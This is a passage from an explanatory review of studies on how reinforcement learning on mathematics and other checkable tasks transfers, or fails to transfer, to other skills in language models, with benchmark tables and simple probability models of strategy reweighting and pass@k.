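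The larger models' advantage over SFT comes partly from reasoning itself, because the SFT models in the main experiment learned to give the final answer directly. A 32-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to reason did better than one trained with SFT to answer directly.

### The same mathematics in two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the influence of the starting model more directly. They used RL to train two models, the same Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on about 48,000 mathematics problems from the study by Huan and colleagues. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. The figures below are percentages.

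| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
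| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one of the two models improved and the other got worse. Both got worse at following instructions, at spotting invented facts and on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Both improved at answering questions about a passage and on one programming test.

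Some of the scores that moved in opposite directions changed too little to mean much. On healthcare exams, for example, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. The differences in planning, tool use and common sense about time are much larger, but they don't show that Qwen and Gemma differ in some basic way, because the Gemma model had already been through Google's post-training and the Qwen model had no post-training before the run. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the run.

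Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model as Huan and colleagues on much the same problems, but several results differed. In Huan and colleagues' run, instruction following improved by 0.8 points and spotting invented facts improved by 5.0. In Cheng and colleagues' run, they fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points. On the planning test, Cheng and colleagues' base model started at 54.3% instead of 10.7%, and the gain was 12 points instead of 55. The 10.7% score was therefore probably due to a problem with how the model gave its answers.

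The large gains on questions about a passage need similar caution. GPT-2 scored 55 on this test in 2019, so a far larger model from 2025 can presumably understand the passages even though it scores 11.8. RL on mathematics may just have taught it to answer in a form that matches the reference answers.

Losses can be equally superficial. In one tool-use problem, the model had to request five facts about axolotls with a single, precisely formatted command. The Qwen base model did this correctly. After RL on mathematics, it wrote the same correct command but then added a request for the tool's output, some made-up further interaction and a repeat of the command, which made the answer wrong. It could still call the tool but no longer stopped at the right moment, which is still a failure for someone running the software.

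### How reweighting strategies can help or harm

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which one mechanism produces both gains and losses. It treats an answer as the result of two steps. Faced with problem x, the language model first picks a strategy z and then uses it to write an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

RL makes a strategy, such as simplifying a problem with algebra or searching through every case, more likely if it solves the training problems. The strategy also becomes more likely on a new problem to the extent that the network represents that problem and the training problems similarly. The strategies that training reinforces most form the favoured set S.

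If training continues to its theoretical limit, the language model uses only strategies in S, and it keeps their original proportions. Let M be the set of strategies that work on the new problem and P₀ the probabilities before RL. The probability of choosing one that works is then

P(choosing a strategy that works) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

where "S and M" means the strategies that belong to both sets.

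Suppose the base model chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and mathematics training favours A and B. Their combined probability is 0.8, so after RL the model chooses A with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, B with 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and never C. How well it does on a new task depends on which strategies work there.

| Strategies that work on the new task | Chance of choosing one before RL | After RL | Effect |
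|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.625 | Gain |
| A or B | 0.80 | 1.00 | Gain |
| A or C | 0.70 | 0.625 | Loss |
| B or C | 0.50 | 0.375 | Loss |
| C only | 0.20 | 0 | Complete failure |

Choosing the right strategy doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the model carries out A correctly 80% of the time, and RL raises its chance of choosing A from 50% to 62.5%, its accuracy on a task that needs A rises from 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% to 0.625 × 0.8 = 50%, even though it is no better at carrying out A.

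The same training can also help one model and harm another. This can happen if there is also a strategy D that never works, and A or C works on the new task. Before RL, a model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D has a 0.6 chance of choosing a strategy that works. RL leaves only A and B, so the chance falls to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. For a model that starts with 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, mainly because RL stops it from trying D. Such differences could explain why Qwen and Gemma diverged.

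SFT behaves differently in this theory because it keeps only the strategies that the example solutions demonstrate. If the examples all use A, the model loses B as well as C, even though B would also have solved the training problems.

To look for such shifts in practice, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after mathematics RL, and used another language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three strategies, while all 16 answers after RL used the same efficient one. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may also use these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in so small a sample.

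The theory is useful mostly for explaining results after the fact. To predict whether mathematics RL will help with contracts, someone would need to know in advance which strategies training favours on contracts and which ones work there. Cheng and colleagues also compare their theory with the benchmark results only qualitatively. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether RL ever creates new ones. Still, it shows that RL can produce mixed results across subjects by giving a model a general preference for certain strategies, without teaching it anything subject-specific.

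### A thousand attempts

If RL reweights strategies, its effect on rare strategies should matter most when a model gets many attempts. Cheng and colleagues therefore sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, in percentages, after RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
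|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Pass@1 and pass@1024 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, halving or doubling that rate would not visibly change pass@1. But halving it lowers the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts from 64% to 40%, and doubling it raises the chance to 87%.

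The AIME results are too fragile to conclude much from. Each contest has 30 problems, and every pass@1024 difference in the table amounts to two of them. On the 2024 contest, Qwen solved one of those two problems in three of 1,024 attempts before RL and the other in only one, and it solved neither after RL. A statistical test found no significant difference.

The BoxNet gains are larger. After training only on mathematics, Gemma went from solving one puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts to solving it in 749. This is consistent with the theory, because a strategy may have had a tiny probability before training without ever appearing in the sample. But the change still matters to anyone using the model, which can now usually solve a puzzle it had almost no chance of solving before.

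### The missing comparison with pre-training

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and short training runs. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200, whereas DeepSeek-R1's first large run lasted 10,400. Longer training might change the results in either direction. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened during the first pass through the data and then levelled off. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to 350 steps, mathematics scores stayed close to the trend from the first 200, but programming and planning scores were harder to predict.

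The evidence on model size is mixed as well. Lu and colleagues saw better transfer in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found no clear trend among the released models. All of this is weak evidence about the largest commercial models, which train on many subjects at once.

Contamination could also distort the scores. Hu and colleagues removed training problems that overlapped with their tests, but they couldn't filter Qwen's pre-training data. If that data included a benchmark question, RL on mathematics may make the model better at retrieving the answer, which would look like transfer. The Gemma and Llama runs make the results less dependent on Qwen, though those models' pre-training data could contain test questions too. The benchmarks also have definite answers, so they don't test whether RL on mathematics improves open-ended conversation.

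The main gap is that none of these studies gave another copy of the same model enough extra pre-training to match RL's gain in mathematics. The SFT runs are the nearest substitute, since SFT also trains a model to predict the next token. When Huan and colleagues used SFT on mathematics alone, most skills outside mathematics and science got worse. DeepSeek's small model also got much worse at programming after further training on mathematics alone. So training a model to predict tokens doesn't make it broadly capable if the text is narrow. This fits the view that pre-training owed much of its breadth to the range of its data, so an obvious next test is to vary the range of RL tasks.

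## Training on many subjects and on work without checkable answers

If RL has looked narrow because developers trained on few kinds of task, training on more subjects should broaden the gains, as Amodei's analogy with GPT-2 suggests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. A model can learn many subjects in one RL run with little interference between them, but subjects left out of the run improve much less, and some get worse.

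### Six subjects in one run

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems whose answers can be checked automatically. It covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model works out a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, without running the program. They took 3,000 problems from each subject and trained Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on each subject separately and on all 18,000 problems together.

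The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it had practised something else, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables without direct practice. Training on other subjects readily raised scores on easier tests of mathematics and programming, and had a smaller effect on the AIME and harder programming contests. Scores barely rose on the tests where they started lowest, such as the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

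Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pre-training explains the pattern. Qwen's training text contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any subject could bring out that knowledge, while the other three subjects were less familiar. They didn't measure how much of each subject the text contained, and some of the tests in the less familiar subjects were also the hardest, so difficulty could explain part of the result.

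The mixed run did about as well in each subject as the specialist run for that subject, and sometimes better. Hu and colleagues had found that two of three subjects got worse after a mixed run, but they used a much smaller model that had already learned long reasoning. The GURU mixture contained the same 3,000 problems as each specialist run plus 15,000 others, so the result shows that the subjects interfered little with one another, but not that training on six subjects is a better use of a fixed budget than training on one.

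Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained on the whole collection. Their 7-billion-weight GURU model averaged 43.3% over 17 benchmarks, against 35.4% for the best of three other RL models built from the same base. One kind of logic puzzle, in which the model works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, accounts for 2.3 points of that 7.9-point lead. GURU scored 39.4% on it, and the others scored 1% or less.

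Two of the benchmarks were outside the six subjects. The 7-billion-weight GURU model scored slightly below one of its rivals on these. The 32-billion-weight version matched the best rival at following instructions and scored 5.5 points higher on LiveBench, a mixed collection of tasks. So most of GURU's advantage came from subjects it was trained on.

Harder practice problems can also narrow the gains. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored higher on AIME (21.7%, compared with 15.8% after training on an unfiltered set) but lower on short Python functions (73.1%, compared with 82.3%).

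### How much the extra subjects add

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew on a wider range of school and university subjects. They started with about 5 million web pages and exercises, used Google's Gemini models to pick out questions with short, checkable answers, and discarded those that Gemini always or never solved. This left about 230,000 questions in subjects including physics, finance and history.

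Answers in these subjects are harder to check than a single number. A simple checker will reject "4.9 N·m" when the answer key has "4.9 J", although the two are the same amount of work. In a sample of answers that Gemini judged correct, the simple checker accepted 22%. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model to compare answers instead, and it accepted 79%.

They also trained copies of two Qwen base models on the mathematics questions alone. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering 14 areas, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. All figures are percentages.

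| Model and test | Before RL | Mathematics only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| 7 billion weights, SuperGPQA | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 |
| 7 billion weights, mathematics | 34.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| 14 billion weights, MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| 14 billion weights, SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| 14 billion weights, mathematics | 37.0 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

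Ma and colleagues emphasise the real advantage of training on all subjects, but training on mathematics alone produced more than 80% of the improvement on MMLU-Pro and about half on SuperGPQA. That is a lot of transfer for a supposedly narrow method. Part of it is probably shallow, because MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and a base model can gain on any exam by learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer.

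The gains were uneven even with every subject in the mixture. The 7-billion-weight model improved by about 17 points in both chemistry and mathematics, but by about 7 in law and biology. A smaller model's law score on SuperGPQA went from 29.3% to 29.4%, while its philosophy score rose by 11.5 points. RL can't easily supply missing facts, so a subject that depends on particular rules may need more training on text as well as more RL.

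### Choosing subjects by how well they transfer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, developed a curriculum that gives more time to subjects whose training seems to help the others. They used much the same six subjects as GURU, with 1,000 problems in each.

Testing a model on every subject after every step would be slow, so their method compares the directions in which different subjects push the weights. If g_m is the gradient from subject m, the direction that training on m works along, then a small step of size η changes the loss on subject j from L_j to approximately

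L_j − η⟨g_m, g_j⟩

The product ⟨g_m, g_j⟩ is positive when the two subjects push the weights in similar directions, so a step on one should reduce the error on the other. For each subject, the method averages this agreement with all the others, ignoring the size of the gradients. It then gives the subject a score

S = 0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability

and samples high-scoring subjects more often. Learnability is high when the model's attempts at a problem are a mixture of successes and failures, which is when GRPO has most to learn from. The transferability score is only a prediction, based on gradients, of how training on one subject will affect the others.

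Mathematics and programming had some of the lowest transferability scores. Yang and colleagues also measured transfer directly, by training on a single subject and testing on the others. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. The GURU study had found that simulation gained little from other subjects, so such rankings evidently depend on the models and tests. GURU also found that mathematics benefited easily from training on other subjects, which is compatible with its low transferability score because GURU's finding doesn't show that training on mathematics helped other subjects much.

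For a model with 1.7 billion weights, average accuracy across the six subjects was 17.8% before RL, 31.8% after training on an equal mixture and 33.9% with the new curriculum. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the figures were 22.2%, 29.2% and 31.3%. The curriculum, which chooses subjects by estimated transfer, added about two points for both models, less than the 7 to 14 points from RL on the equal mixture. Every benchmark came from one of the six trained subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curriculum would help with other subjects.

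### Mathematics against conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how RL on checkable problems affects open-ended work, such as helping with a difficult email, and how RL on open-ended work affects checkable problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, several times. Each run used the same algorithm, 5,000 prompts and about 61,000 attempts, and the runs differed only in which prompts and reward they used.

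The prompts were competition math problems, web questions from General-Reasoner, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a checker or from a reward model that scored responses without a reference answer.

Two of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, were open-ended and used another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

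| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Contest mathematics (AIME) | Python (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
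| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

What the model had trained on made little difference to its mathematics and programming scores. The model trained on chat prompts scored nearly as high on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, even though only about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The mathematics-trained model scored slightly higher on the AIME, and the two models scored almost the same in programming.

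Conversational ability depended much more on the training. When a checker graded the answers, AlpacaEval scores stayed between 30% and 35%, whether the prompts were contest problems or questions from many subjects. More data of the same kind didn't help either. General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-weight model trained on 46 times as many questions and scored 30.3%. Using a reward model made little difference on mathematics prompts, where there isn't much to judge beyond the answer, but a large difference on chat.

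These results count against the strongest version of the narrowness claim. Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although it included almost no programming, and produced about 70% of the Arena-Hard improvement that chat training did. Training on varied conversation improved everything in the table, so RL need not be narrow. But the results support a more limited claim, that RLVR does less for qualities a checker doesn't measure. Tone, clarity and how well responses met the user's needs improved far less without direct training.

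The same runs help show whether gains are narrow because the reward carries too little information or because of the choice of training tasks. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with a reward model, whose graded scores could carry more information, raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points. With the reward model kept, switching the prompts from mathematics to web questions added another 13.5 points, and switching from web questions to chat added 13.4 more. The larger gains from changing the prompts favour task choice as the explanation. The test is imperfect because a reward model rewards different qualities from a checker, and the chat prompts closely resemble the AlpacaEval requests.

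### Learning to answer, and learning to converse

Some of the transfer in Yin and colleagues' table comes from correcting the base model's failure to end its responses. On Arena-Hard, the base model ran to the length limit in a quarter of its responses, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Stopping at the right time improves any response, but it has little to do with the quality of the advice.

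The programming scores also depend on format. HumanEval scores were 7.3% for a run stopped after one pass through the mathematics prompts and 81.1% after five passes. Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings mostly to how quickly each run learned the expected response format. Format explains less of the improvement in mathematics. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6%, and badly formatted answers were rare even before training.

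They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Mathematics RL raised its HumanEval score from 54.9% to 56.7% and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. Chat training with the reward model raised AlpacaEval to 35.1%. The model's mathematics score rose by only about 3 points, so there was less improvement to transfer. Still, the contrast with the Qwen model suggests that much of Qwen's large improvement outside mathematics came from learning how to respond properly, which developers of a released model would get from ordinary post-training anyway.

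Training on an equal mixture of mathematics and chat, with the reward model scoring the answers, worked fairly well. It kept the gains in mathematics and reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval. When Yin and colleagues trained in two stages, the order mattered. Mathematics RL after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, although the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

An AI judge is a weak substitute for the person who asked the question. When Yin and colleagues replaced the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the chat-trained model's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. A score such as 61.2% therefore reflects one judge's preferences rather than a general level of ability.

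The judge and the reward model may also share biases, because developers train both to predict or imitate what people like. If both favour confident, neatly organised responses, training will produce more of them and raise test scores, even if the advice is no better. After adjusting for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard, at 77.0% against 62.8%, so those two features don't explain its lead. Only people who know the subject, or who later find out whether the advice worked, could rule out subtler shared biases.

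### What AI companies buy

AI companies have been widening their range of RL tasks, and by early 2026 the main areas of growth were office work and more realistic software engineering. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Excel in which the model builds a pivot table, a copy of a Bloomberg terminal in which it calculates a company's growth rate, and tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One of their interviewees thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the work. A founder of a company that builds environments said mathematics tasks were easy to create but didn't transfer as well to other abilities, which fits Yang and colleagues' findings on gradients.

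In September 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it went on the environments themselves. Developers spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

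These purchases show which skills developers think are worth training, but they give little evidence of whether skills transfer, because a company that expected no transfer would buy tasks for every kind of work it wanted its model to do, and one that expected variety to produce general ability would also buy many different tasks. Knowing which tasks companies no longer need to buy would be more informative. If training on three accounting packages made a model good at a fourth, a developer wouldn't need to buy tasks for the fourth, but AI companies don't publish such comparisons.

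Companies don't use all the environments they buy for RL. They also use them as tests or to collect successful attempts for SFT, and the suppliers often don't know which. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should draw on common skills and not be too unlike one another. That would make transfer within a collection easier, but the collection would be less varied than you would expect from the number of tasks.

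### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agent tasks are a harder test of generality because a new environment can change the available actions as well as the subject. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on one text-based environment at a time and tested them on all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), questions answered with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (AlfWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). These are the changes in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

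| Trained on | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Worst change elsewhere | Best change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 | +18.5 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 | +5.6 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The model had learned how that shop worked, which helped with any purchase there but with little else.

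*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights in four environments, including the shop and household described above. Success in environments outside the training fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, training on household chores lowered one version's success rate in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas Xi and colleagues' model had improved there by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues' model had reached 34.4% through a short period of RL in the shop, so part of the drop was the loss of what it had recently learned there.

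Realism didn't explain which environments did the least harm, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other abilities better than training on household chores. Liu and colleagues noticed that the less harmful environments gave the model more text to sort through and usually needed longer plans. To test the first factor, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the attempts. This raised one shop-trained model's success at household chores from 17.0% to 25.8%, which was above its level before RL. In most other cases, the extra details only reduced the damage. Some of the narrowness therefore came from clean, repetitive descriptions, which are easy for people building environments to change.

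Transfer looks better when the new tasks resemble the old ones. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that sells computer parts in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. Another language model marked each response against a list of requirements written by experts, such as noticing that a power supply was too weak for a graphics card. Such lists are a way to grade work that has no single correct answer.

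The pass rate on new tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 points. The 7.4-point gain was in customer service for a different shop, and the other two benchmarks also tested the use of software tools. This is good evidence of transfer between similar office jobs, though not to unrelated work, and it comes from a much larger model than the ones in the other experiments. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells RL environments.

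Two other studies varied the number of environments. In one of them, *EnvFactory* (2026), models were trained with SFT and RL on 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments, each a set of tools. Models trained on more environments did better on unfamiliar tools. The paper reports diminishing returns because going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain was to be expected even without diminishing returns.

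The other study, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The artificial set led to better scores in mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. The more varied set therefore gave broader gains despite having fewer problems, as we would expect from Amodei's argument. But the sets also differed in that one was real and the other artificial, so variety may not be the only cause.

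### When wide coverage counts as generality

Suppose developers eventually build RL tasks for most kinds of paid work. Their models could become useful almost everywhere without transferring much from one kind of work to another. If c is the share of tasks that the training covers, d the average gain on those tasks and t the average gain on the rest, then the average gain over all tasks is

c × d + (1 − c) × t

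Suppose training adds d = 40 points on the tasks it covers and t = 3 points on the rest, which is close to Xi and colleagues' averages. The average gain is then 6.7 points if training covers 10% of tasks, 21.5 if it covers half, and 36.3 if it covers 90%. As coverage grows, the model looks more general to someone who picks tasks at random, but the gain on any task left out of training is still 3 points.

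Much of pre-training's breadth probably came from covering many subjects, so it would be inconsistent to call pre-training general but dismiss RL on many subjects as mere coverage. For most users, it makes no difference whether a model does their accounts well because it practised accounting or because it practised something else. But a collection of RL tasks covers less than the web does, and it is most likely to leave out work that is rare or hard to grade.

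A count of tasks can also exaggerate coverage if the tasks all follow the same rules, as Zhang and colleagues warn. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training often also keeps the software that runs the agent the same while the tasks change.

In these terms, Amodei expects t to grow as c does. If so, developers can stop adding new kinds of work to training well before they have covered them all. If t stays near 3 points, every new kind of work will need its own training.

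## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

If RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then, it determines which of the model's skills are dependable but can't add any that pre-training didn't provide. RL could still help in many subjects, because an ability that works once in a hundred tries is useless to most people.

Tests of released models mostly show that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, while the model gains a few new abilities and loses a larger number. In smaller experiments where researchers control the pre-training, RL adds abilities, but only ones close to what the model can already do.

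### How a better model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the easy one in 20% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. RL raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90% but lowers it on the hard one to 0.1%, perhaps because the model now favors the approach that works on the easy problem and rarely tries the unusual one that solves the hard problem. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of that probability over the two problems.

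| Attempts | Easy, before | Hard, before | Pass@k before | Easy, after | Hard, after | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 11 | 90 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 18.3 | 53.8 | 100 | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 100 | 9.5 | 54.8 |

RL has quadrupled single-attempt accuracy, but the original model solves more problems when both models get at least nine attempts at each. The new model is therefore better for someone who wants a single answer, while the original is better for someone whose software can check a hundred. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and that RL can leave the model unable to solve those problems.

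A model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so whether it can solve a problem is a matter of degree. Researchers therefore have to choose how many attempts to allow. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. After 8,192 failures, that limit is about one success in 2,700 attempts.

### Base models that overtake their successors

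*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the versions from before RL caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

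They also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. All scores are percentages.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
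| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems when given 256 attempts at each, but most of that loss came late. In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled and pass@256 barely changed. After that, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on the new ones, so the model was increasingly learning the training set. At 128 problems per step, it went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. The table is therefore better evidence that too much practice on a small set narrows a model than that RL always narrows it.

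Lists of the individual problems solved are stronger evidence that RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published sample of programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including only one it hadn't solved before.

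Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that were easiest to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved seven problems in under 5% of its attempts, and it had a valid solution to at least five of them. The RL model had solved six problems that rarely, and it had a valid solution to four. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

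Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) dispute this interpretation, arguing that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, some of the lost "solutions" were only lucky guesses. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole loss, but they covered too few problems to show how much of it guessing does explain.

Even if RL only improves reliability, it still has much room to improve. The base model could solve 69.1% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while models trained with six versions of RL solved only 24% to 28% in one attempt. Imitation, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

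In a conference talk in late 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that was near the frontier that summer, gave the same result. They applied their conclusion only to the RL methods then used in open research, and suggested that more varied tasks, better exploration and interaction with tools might overcome the limit.

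RL doesn't always reduce coverage. In a small experiment in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), RL raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved within 256 tries from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta took this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is a reasonable conclusion for the 94.5% of problems the model solved before RL, but the extra 2.4 points are problems it hadn't solved in 256 tries, so they can't show that it already knew how.

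### What longer training gained and lost

*ProRL* (2025) gave the main evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. It reported that a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, solved problems that its starting model never solved. The researchers modified the training algorithm, GRPO, to keep the model from narrowing to a few approaches over the long run. For example, GRPO limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, so they periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version of the model, which let it move further from where it began.

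Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later compared the released ProRL models with the model they were trained from in *The Invisible Leash*, using up to 16,384 attempts per problem on some tasks. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this study. These are the results for the second released version.

| Problems solved at least once | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after RL | 1,349 | 1,039 |
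| Only after RL | 9 | 39 |
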